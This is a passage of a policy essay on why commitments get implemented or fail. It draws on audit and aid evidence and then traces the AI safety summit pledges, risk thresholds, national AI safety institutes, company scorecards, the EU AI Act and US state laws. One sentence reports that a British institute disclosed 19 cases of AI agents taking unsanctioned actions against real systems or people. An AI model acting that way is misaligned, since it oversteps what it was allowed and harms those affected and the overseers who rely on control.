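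Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest ones improved.

This experiment is stronger evidence than anything in the dispute between Chayes and Downs, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. The auditors already had the skills and equipment to measure accurately, so the false reports came from their incentives. (Company pledges on AI safety raise the same issue when a company picks and pays its own tester.) The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most, because the random assignment of auditors, the common pool and the repeat measurements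 were introduced together.

It also depended on the regulator agreeing to the reform and on plants expecting the regulator to act on high readings. If Gujarat's regulator had excused high readings, as Udaipur's health officials excused absences, honest audits would probably have made the records more accurate without reducing pollution.

### More discretion for field staff

Gujarat's reform worked partly by taking choices away, but Dan Honig argues that many agencies should give their staff more freedom. *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) compares more than 14,000 projects by nine international aid organisations and adds case studies from Liberia and South Africa. Organisations that gave field staff more freedom tended to do better in unpredictable places and where success was hard to measure, as in reforming a ministry. Head office can manage road building from a distance because it can measure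 the kilometres built, but it has no good measure of whether civil servants trust a new procedure. If it demands one, staff may hold workshops just to report attendance.

The evidence is correlational, and the success ratings come largely from the organisations' own evaluations. Organisations with looser controls may also attract better staff or rate themselves more generously. But the argument fits Oakland and the Paris Declaration, where head-office rules made it hard to adapt or cooperate.

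Udaipur is an obvious objection, since officials there used their discretion over exempt days to protect absent nurses. Discretion helps only if enough officials would use it for the policy's purpose. Suppose a pesticide inspector who follows a fixed checklist finds 20 dangerous products a year. With discretion, a committed inspector finds 30, while one who avoids the work finds 5. If a share w of inspectors are committed, discretion is better when 30w + 5(1 − w) is more than 20, that is, when w is above 60%. An agency that doesn't know whether its share is 40% or 80% can't use Honig's averages to decide whether to give its inspectors discretion.

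A second experiment with Gujarat's regulator makes discretion look better. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues roughly doubled the number of inspections at some plants, but required the regulator to choose the extra ones at random. Pollution hardly fell. They estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones, because officials had some idea of which plants were worst. The estimate relies on a model of how the regulator behaves as well as on the random assignment. Still, Gujarat gained from restricting its auditors, whose income had depended on pleasing the plants they measured, but would have lost from restricting its inspectors in this way. Inspectors can take bribes too, but in this case most of their choices seem to have served the regulator's purpose.

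A sensible compromise is to let staff decide where to go and what to try, while someone outside their chain of command checks a random sample of results. That would have left Udaipur's nurses free to vaccinate children in the villages, as long as a visitor could sometimes confirm they were there.

### Which remedies need a willing government

Clearer texts, training, extra time and discretion all depend on somebody in charge wanting the result. So does most funding, because a government that doesn't care about a pledge can spend the grant and change little. Independent audits need less goodwill, because only the regulator has to care about clean air, not the factory's managers or the auditor. But a government that wants to avoid bad news can decline to set up audits, or abolish them.

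Penalties that other governments can apply are the main exception. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were hard to monitor and ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. The rules changed in 1978 to require separate tanks for ballast water, which an inspector can see in port. Any port could then turn away or detain a tanker without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty and some of the scholars they criticise credit the easier inspection, but both were introduced at the same time. The tanker's home government no longer had to be willing to enforce the rules, as long as enough ports enforced them. Such penalties work on ships and banks because they need access to other countries, which a village clinic does not.

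Outside rewards can also make a government willing to comply for as long as they last, as the prospect of EU membership seems to have done in Serbia. Rewards and penalties can backfire when a government is unable to comply, because it may respond by copying a law it can't enforce.

When outsiders can't tell whether a government is unable or unwilling to carry out a commitment, they can offer money that depends on verified results. For the pesticide pledge, a fund might pay a regulator $500 for every sample it tests, with a foreign laboratory rechecking a few at random. A regulator that lacked only money would have good reason to accept, while one that didn't want to find dangerous products would tend to refuse or to test very little. But the poorest regulators would need an advance for their first laboratory, and an unwilling government could take the advance and do nothing more. The Multilateral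 Fund reduced this risk by paying many of its later grants in instalments, after verifying that the country had made the agreed reductions.

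## What national bodies have done with AI safety commitments

Nearly all commitments on AI safety are voluntary. Governments and companies have made most of them at a series of summits since 2023, mainly about "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. No fund pays governments in verified instalments for keeping these commitments, and countries that break them face no equivalent of a port's power to turn away ships that break international rules.

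### What governments promised

The summit series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In a written statement to the UK Parliament, a minister said the declaration committed countries to work together on a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks. Ten of the countries and the EU also met AI companies there. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together.

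| Summit | Governments and organisations that signed | What they undertook on risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To build a shared scientific understanding |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | To identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the next summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 signatories | To give priority to safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI |
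| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Nothing specific |

The Paris figure comes from The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement, which eTrade for all describes as more modest than the earlier ones. Both countries and China joined the New Delhi declaration. In that text, published by the AI Impact Summit (2026), governments "take note" of initiatives six times and use "voluntary" ten times, but never use the words "risk" or "threshold".

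Later agreements have mostly created forums for discussion. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists safe AI development among the new organisation's purposes.

### What companies promised

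Companies have made separate, usually more specific pledges. In 2023 the G7 governments wrote the Hiroshima code, a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Until September 2024 the OECD consulted the public on how to apply the code (Digital Policy Alert, *Closed consultation on application of Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*). The OECD then set up a scheme in which companies describe their own practices.

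Also in 2023, leading American developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as security. Sixteen companies from several continents went further in the commitments published by the AI Seoul Summit (2024). They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit.

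At the New Delhi summit, companies pledged to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test models better in underrepresented languages and cultures (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The computer scientist Stuart Russell was pleased that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained that people had discussed in the corridors risks from child safety to loss of control, but that none of these reached the official outcome.

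### The Seoul ministers and risk thresholds

Of the governments' commitments, the Seoul commitment on thresholds is the easiest to trace because it set a task and a deadline. A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which someone must do more about a risk. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. A risk threshold for AI would similarly limit the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold would depend on what a model can do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and a compute threshold would depend on how much computation was used to train it.

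Ministers signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) on 22 May 2024. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without mitigation, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, less than nine months away. A government could satisfy almost all of this without agreeing to a threshold. The ministers also didn't name a body to do the work or any funding to pay for it.

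The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, was much firmer than the statement. It described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". An evaluator who worked from the announcement would expect agreed thresholds, when the statement gives reason to expect only some proposals.

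The OECD took up the subject first. It had not signed the statement, but most of the signatories are members. It held a public consultation from 26 July, nine weeks after Seoul, to 10 September. The OECD's *Seeking your views* asked whether thresholds based on computing power were appropriate, what other kinds would be useful and what developers should have to do when a system crossed one.

An expert survey followed, which the OECD ran with researchers from Oxford University and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part and 116 finished. The participants rated 98 statements. They broadly agreed that:

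- neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone;
- outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed one;
- training compute should not be the only basis for judging a risk unacceptable;
- companies should disclose a breach publicly.

The surveyed experts disagreed about how to justify a particular threshold and how many levels there should be. Beyond disclosure, they didn't agree on what a company should do after a breach, which is a serious gap, since thresholds exist to trigger action. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked respondents whether thresholds were a good idea, and that the survey may have implied they were. The survey also measured only experts' views, so it can't show what the 28 signatories would have accepted.

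The researchers presented preliminary results to an OECD expert group in November 2024 (OECD, 2025). The British AI Safety Institute and the OECD then held a two-hour session in Paris on 7 February 2025, a few days before the summit. The programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, cited the Seoul ambition, and the speakers came from companies, research groups, the nuclear and aviation fields and the EU's AI Office. Afterwards the two bodies published a blog post, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. It ends with open questions, including what anyone should do when a system crosses a threshold, and a contact address for people working on them.

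The Paris statement contained no thresholds. The full survey report came out in August 2025, six months after the deadline. The governments' text at New Delhi no longer covered the subject.

The undertaking produced a consultation, a survey, a panel discussion and a report. On a generous reading of the statement, the governments partly kept their word, since some of the 98 statements could pass for proposals, but the British government's reading implies that they fell short entirely. Of the 28 signatories, only the United Kingdom appears as an organiser of this work. Two of the signatory governments also changed hands before the deadline, Britain's in July 2024, when Donelan lost her seat, and America's in January 2025.

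Elsewhere, the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Neither threshold can count as an effect of the pledge, because European legislators had settled their figure before the ministers met in Seoul, and California was not a party to the pledge. The OECD survey probably does count as an effect.

### AI safety institutes

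The British body that helped organise the Paris session was the first AI safety institute, a kind of national public body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Governments have given these institutes very different amounts of money and placed them in quite different organisations.

| Country | Start | Host | Early funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Science and technology ministry | £100 million, first given to a predecessor |
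| United States | November 2023 | NIST, the federal standards agency | $10 million for 2024 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million, given to the centre in 2022 |
| Canada | November 2024 | Industry ministry | C$50 million over five years |

The sums cover different periods, and Singapore's includes work that began before its centre became an institute. Even so, they may help explain why Britain has been so prominent. Its institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, a large number for this kind of work.

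None of the four began with the legal power to demand a model from a developer or to block its release. They test models that companies choose to share or that are publicly available. These tests can still be valuable. According to the World Internet Conference, the British institute had evaluated more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025. In July 2026 the institute disclosed 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real systems or people.

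Two of the institutes have changed their names and part of their purpose. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security and leave aside bias and free speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on helping industry and on national competitiveness. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in its international work.

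Both renamed institutes still test models for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity, so their new names don't prove that they have abandoned their work. A security label may also protect a budget from politicians who dislike the word "safety". But the changes make the record harder to follow, because a researcher who counted "AI safety institutes" by name would find fewer in 2026 than in 2024 even if none had closed.

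Some governments also joined the international network of AI safety institutes before they had a dedicated institute. Australia became a founding member in November 2024 but announced its own institute only a year later, with opening planned for early 2026. The Seoul ministers had allowed for this by referring to "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". Membership is therefore a poor guide to how many people a country employs to test models.

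### What the institutes' network has delivered

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the UK government announced that the network would drop "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator.

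Most of the work of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has gone into learning how to run the same test in different countries. In a pilot in late 2024, members tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and compared how differences in method affected the results. The network reported what it learned about procedure, not how the model performed. A second exercise tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A third exercise, described by the UK AI Security Institute, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises include every member except the United States.

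In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out what the members agreed on and what remained open. By July the members had also produced a joint best-practice guide (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). The guide, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), shows testers practical steps such as running an evaluation, tracking the results and finding errors in it.

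At Seoul, the ministers also planned to share best practices through their institutes and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. Twenty-six months later, a shared document existed, which is a better record than that of the thresholds. The ministers had assigned this task to bodies whose staff already did such work, and no government had to accept any limits.

The guide is a modest output. It can make two institutes' results comparable, which matters if a developer is to face one set of tests instead of ten. The network has published no evidence on whether the guide has changed what any company does before releasing a model.

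### How many governments act on their commitments

The institutes cover only a few rich countries and Kenya. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 countries. Researchers in each country looked for public evidence of what the government had done between November 2023 and September 2025, and answered up to 382 questions on subjects from children's rights to cybersecurity. A separate team reviewed their answers.

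Of the 135 governments, 128 showed some commitment to responsible AI. (A foreword to the report gives 126.) The average score was about 35 out of 100. Adams and colleagues checked 17 policy topics in each country and found a law, policy or strategy in 42% of cases. They found evidence of implementation in 55% of those cases, and in 45% of those in developing countries. This suggests that roughly 23% of all cases had both a framework and some evidence of implementation (42% × 55%).

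Even the 55% figure overstates implementation in one respect, because a single government initiative is enough to count. Of the 104 countries with some active framework, 70 had run training courses or workshops as part of implementation, but only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 a system for monitoring and evaluation. The figure may also understate implementation, because the researchers could count only what was public, and a policy adopted in mid-2025 had little time to show results by September.

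The index also measures something different from the summit pledges. Adams and colleagues accept an international agreement as evidence only if it is binding within the country, so a signature at Bletchley or Seoul does not count. Safety and security is one topic among 17, and much of the rest concerns matters that the Seoul ministers barely touched, such as labour rights. The finding that 128 governments have a commitment and far fewer have a working oversight body is good evidence about AI policy in general, but it does not show how often governments keep their promises on frontier AI.

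In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) come closer to the subject of the summits. They read the laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that matter as markets or rule-makers but have no frontier developer, and recorded each provision on four tasks: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

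Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of these tasks, and eleven nominally covered all four, but only five had more than one provision on each. Only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as a system's capabilities, so there is little national law that an agreed capability threshold could be added to.

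This looks like isomorphic mimicry, but the mapping by Schwab and colleagues can't establish that it is. A strategy document may be an early step towards a law, and they describe Kenya and Nigeria as drafting some of the most demanding duties on developers in the sample. They also count a sentence in a guideline and a section of a statute as one provision each, and they don't cover enforcement. They describe the study as a working draft, with data as of 30 July 2026.

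How far these countries should try to bind developers is also debatable. The analyst Anton Leicht thinks that middle powers can't constrain frontier companies and would do better to govern how people use the models. On that view, it is realistic for a country to regulate the banks and hospitals that use AI and leave the developer alone. Schwab and colleagues reply that some dangers are fixed when a company trains a model and carry over into every product built on it, so rules for users come too late. They seem right about dangers such as help with biological weapons, but a rule for the bank may be enough to deal with a biased credit-scoring tool.

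The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 2026. About two-thirds had what it calls relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half had them for laws and policies. Fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing, in which specialists try to make a system misbehave. About a quarter had them for incident reporting, and about a fifth had them for controls on deployment.

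"Relatively stable" is a judgement call, and the report's contributors include large AI developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The 24 countries were also chosen to suit the report's own analysis, so the percentages don't represent the world as a whole. Still, Adams and colleagues, who used different countries and questions, also found that rules and policies are common while the ability to check and intervene is rarer.

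Nigeria signed the Seoul ministerial statement. Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, questioned 27 Nigerian lawyers and held a group discussion with seven more. The lawyers had limited confidence in their institutions' capacity to govern AI. Okoro and colleagues also cite the criticism that Nigeria's AI strategy imposes no binding duties and sets no timetable for compliance. The 27 volunteered from a WhatsApp group of about 400. Most answered before or shortly after the Seoul summit, so their answers help describe the starting point but can't show whether the pledge changed anything.

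### How companies score on their own pledges

Researchers can compare companies more directly, because each one made its promises in its own name. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the eight White House commitments of 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

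Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%, close to the overall mean, so the average was low mainly because the rest disclosed nothing relevant.

Wang and colleagues scored what companies had made public, not what they did. A company might protect its weights well but say little about it, partly to avoid helping thieves, or it might publish an impressive policy that its engineers ignore. The 17% figure therefore doesn't measure how easy the weights are to steal. It does show that outsiders had almost no means of checking whether most companies had kept this promise. A company could have given them a way to check without revealing its defences, for instance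 by publishing an outside auditor's conclusion. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

The scores cover only the White House pledges. For the Seoul pledge, it is easier to check whether companies published what they promised than to establish what effect it had. The OECD's account of the Paris session lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as having published safety frameworks with thresholds. Some companies had therefore produced documents on thresholds by the deadline, while the governments had not.

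Anthropic had published its framework in 2023 and Google DeepMind had published its own a few days before the Seoul summit, so neither needed the summit's pledge to do so. Meta published its framework in February 2025, about a week before the Paris summit. The pledge is therefore more likely to have influenced Meta, although competition or expected regulation could also explain the timing. Each company chose its own thresholds and can revise them. A published framework shows that a company kept its promise to publish one, but not whether it would delay a profitable model that crossed a threshold.

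### Binding law in Europe and an accord with deadlines in Washington

The EU AI Act puts some of the same ideas into law. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, including risk assessment for the most capable models. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. None of the institutes in the table above began with comparable powers.

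Adams and colleagues recorded 76 cases since their previous edition in which a country's protection on some topic became enforceable. They attribute 51 of these to a single law, the AI Act, which they counted separately for each of the 21 EU members they assessed. A binding law guarantees less about implementation, which they checked country by country.

Each EU member had to designate its own national authorities for the Act by 2 August 2025, and many missed the date, much as they do with directives. Schwab and colleagues summarise Leicht as saying that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the Act and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. A European citizen may therefore have a legal right before a national office is fully staffed to enforce it. The AI Office deals with general-purpose models directly, so the delay in designating national authorities matters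 less for frontier AI than for, say, software that screens job applicants.

The United States has taken a voluntary route with unusually short deadlines. On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes the background. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 3 December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

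These promises are much easier to check than the Seoul ministers' one. It will be clear whether each of the six named companies has hired an auditor by the end of the year, whereas nobody could tell which of the 28 signatories had failed to develop a proposal. But the standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month later, so an auditor could start work without an agreed list of things to examine. If the companies also choose and pay their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat used to, a signed contract on 31 December will be little evidence of how frank the first audit will be.

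## What the implementation literature predicts for AI safety commitments

Research on development programmes, budgets and treaties suggests six predictions about AI safety commitments. Some describe things that have already begun, so a fair test of each prediction is whether it holds from 2027 on. The confidence levels are judgements, because AI pledges don't yet have a long enough record to calculate them from.

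A pledge to test frontier models depends on about eight steps in each country. A ministry has to take it on, the finance ministry has to pay, and the agency has to hire specialists. The developer has to hand over the model before release, and someone has to set a threshold. The testers have to finish in time and report any bad result, and somebody has to act on it. If each step has a 90% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance that all eight happen is 43% (0.9⁸). It is 66% if each step has a 95% chance, and 17% if each has an 80% chance. This calculation is only an illustration. It has the same weaknesses as Pressman and Wildavsky's count, and it doesn't identify which steps will fail.

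### Strategies and institutes will come sooner than tests with consequences

A government can publish a strategy or open an institute on its own and get credit immediately. To act on the results of a safety test, it needs legal power and must be willing to delay a product that an important company wants to sell.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House in April 2026 with its ability to find software vulnerabilities. Officials considered requiring developers to prove that such models were safe before releasing them, but the order that followed in June only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to them.

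By the end of 2028, researchers could count how many of the ten members of the institutes' network have delayed, restricted or required changes to a model because of a public body's own safety test. Three or fewer would support the prediction, and six or more would refute it. Confidence in the prediction is 85%. A low count wouldn't prove that the tests have no effect, because a developer may quietly fix what an institute finds. Governments can also act in other ways, as in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and a related model, Fable.

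### Countries will differ more in practice than on paper

The wording of a commitment is easy to copy. CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI, including the companies' Seoul pledge, six state bills and the EU's Code of Practice, and found four duties in all of them: keep a safety framework, publish it at least in part, assess a model's risks, and reduce them. Staff and laboratories are much harder to copy, which may partly explain why countries with the same postal rule differed so much in how well they handled misaddressed letters.

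A test of the prediction that countries differ more in practice than on paper should use the same list of tasks for both. Suppose five countries have rules on 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8 of ten tasks, and outsiders can find a completed example from the past year for 0, 1, 2, 6 and 9 of them. The standard deviation is then 0.7 on paper and 3.4 in practice. An equal or smaller spread in practice would count against the prediction. The test should include only countries with a working institute, because the others may all score zero in practice, which would shrink the spread for a reason unrelated to the prediction. Confidence in the prediction is 80%.

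Existing indexes are inadequate for this. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites a comparison of seven AI-readiness indexes that found average correlations of only 33–47% between them. Albayaydh and Flechais also argue that national scores can't capture what happens in people's homes. Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, but in their example a domestic worker in Amman doesn't know that the living-room camera streams to someone's phone, and has nowhere to complain.

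### A few central actors will do better than many regulators

Andrews found that African governments scored higher on budget tasks carried out by a few central actors than on tasks spread across many. The EU AI Act allows a similar comparison, because the Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models while national authorities supervise most other AI systems.

The central half has kept to its schedule. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information the same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some questions concerned security and outside evaluations of models. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies,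 and the requests don't by themselves establish a breach, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out.

The part of the EU AI Act that national authorities enforce is behind schedule. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, an amending law of July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others. Romania should have designated its authorities by August 2025, but Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, written after the amendment, describes the telecoms regulator as only "proposed" for the lead role, alongside the central bank, the financial supervisor and the data protection authority.

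The difference may be due to lobbying rather than centralisation, because the high-risk rules affect far more companies and so gave more of them cause to seek a delay. The amendment also tightened the Act in one respect. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that, from 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent.

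The prediction holds if, by the end of 2028, the AI Office has formally evaluated at least one model and fewer than half of the member states have completed an inspection of a high-risk system. It fails if most states have completed such an inspection and the AI Office has formally evaluated no models. Confidence in the prediction is 70%.

### Whoever writes the procedures will decide what "intolerable" means

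At Seoul, the companies promised to set thresholds for "intolerable" risk, and the ministers postponed deciding on shared thresholds. Someone still has to turn such commitments into rules that an inspector can apply, usually long after the negotiations end. The AI Act sets broad duties for developers of the most capable models, and a Code of Practice written by independent experts fills in the details. For example, the Code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report harm to someone's health.

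California is a partial exception. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Legislators thus set the severity threshold, but each developer still decides in its own framework what probability of such harm is too high.

Even a precise threshold can leave room for interpretation. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Brookings wrote that no current model had reached this level, yet expected the law to cover five to eight companies. CSIS, using outside estimates from May 2026, counted three such models from two companies. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make as it carries out the law.

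To test the prediction, researchers could take the first ten enforcement actions that depend on how serious a risk is and trace who wrote the wording that decided each one. In at least seven, that wording should come from a code, a guideline or a company's framework rather than a statute or a summit text (85% confidence).

### Agencies that promote industry will read pledges narrowly

An official whose minister wants investment has little to gain from interpreting a safety pledge broadly. America's CAISI has to support industry and national competitiveness as well as test models, and Canada's institute is part of the industry ministry. Such agencies will probably keep working on the risks that worry the security services and drop those where action would mainly inconvenience domestic companies.

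The number of tests an agency runs is a poor measure of how well it carries out a commitment. CAISI, for example, has added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers whose models it tests before release, so it may be testing more while looking for fewer kinds of harm. The British institute also narrowed its work, although its host is a science ministry.

A better test would give several agencies the same 50 incident descriptions and ask which fall within their remit. If agencies that promote industry accept as many as the others, the prediction is wrong. Confidence in the prediction is only 60%, because there are few agencies to compare, and a government that cares little about AI risk may choose both to give the commitment to an agency that promotes industry and to interpret it narrowly.

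### Exceptions will grow once attention fades

In Udaipur, the nurses' absences gradually turned into "exempt days". The EU's Code of Practice has two possible equivalents. A developer normally has to bring in an outside evaluator for its most capable models, but may go without one if the model is similar to another that counts as safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Both exceptions are sensible, but they depend on facts the developer knows better than the AI Office does.

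If the literature is right, developers will use these exceptions for a growing share of their models, say two in ten in the first year and six in ten in the third. The share could also rise for a harmless reason, such as more of the releases being small updates. The AI Office could check by sending a random sample of exempt models to outside evaluators. If exempt models fail as often as the others, the exceptions have become a loophole for models that should be evaluated.

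Confidence: 65%, and only on the condition that attention does fade. In late 2026 it was still rising.

### Where development programmes are a poor guide

Most of the evidence behind these predictions comes from programmes in which many agencies serve many people, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers in a few countries. If each of 28 signatories had the 43% chance from the illustration, about 12 would carry out the pledge. In pesticide regulation, 12 working regulators would be a real gain. But if nearly all frontier models come from two of the 28 countries, there is only a 19% chance that both will carry out the pledge (0.43²) and a 32% chance that neither will, whatever the other 26 do. Averages across 135 countries therefore matter much less than decisions in Washington, Beijing, Brussels and a few American state capitals.

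Development research on capacity mostly compares rich governments with poor ones, but in AI even a rich government may know less than the company it supervises. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers accept that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. One of those writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to the project to OpenAI. Regulators and companies evidently hire from the same small pool, and companies can usually pay more.

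Delay does more harm when the technology keeps changing, because a test designed for one AI model may be useless for the next, whereas a village clinic needs much the same from its nurse after five years. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that a California law signed in September 2026 requires AI auditors to register from January 2029, although a later order brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. If a developer releases a major model every six months, four generations will appear between the signing and the original date. Definitions may also be slow to update. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill's final text dropped the attorney general's power to make rules and instead has the Department of Technology send recommendations to the legislature.

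Companies also make many of the pledges themselves. This removes several ministries from the chain, but it leaves companies to carry out promises meant to restrain them. Gujarat's factories are therefore a better guide than Kenya's education ministry. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, warned that companies could pick and choose among voluntary norms. But Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states still make the decisive choices when such soft commitments are negotiated and carried out.

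The biggest difference may be that the implementation literature mostly describes slow erosion inside agencies, whereas American AI policy has changed abruptly at the top. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and in December 2025 ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that required a "kill switch" for dangerous models, but two years later he was promoting one. No one would have predicted either leader's reversal by studying how agencies behave. The risk of sudden reversals is also a reason for caution about central offices. They may work better than 27 scattered regulators, but one leader can close them more easily.

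### Voluntary practice can harden into law

The strongest argument against pessimism is that some voluntary promises are becoming law. In May 2024, companies only pledged to publish safety frameworks. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish them and to report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. In Europe, following the voluntary Code is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now restrict access to a model as well as fine its developer.

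For the few companies that matter most, the step from pledge to law took less than two years. The table, based on CSIS's comparison, shows which of the pledged provisions were kept in law.

| Provision | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | As in California | Required |
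| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Removed | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | No | No | No | No |

CSIS concludes that modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while more demanding ones failed. California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. New York also dropped such a requirement after fierce opposition. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 also narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection.

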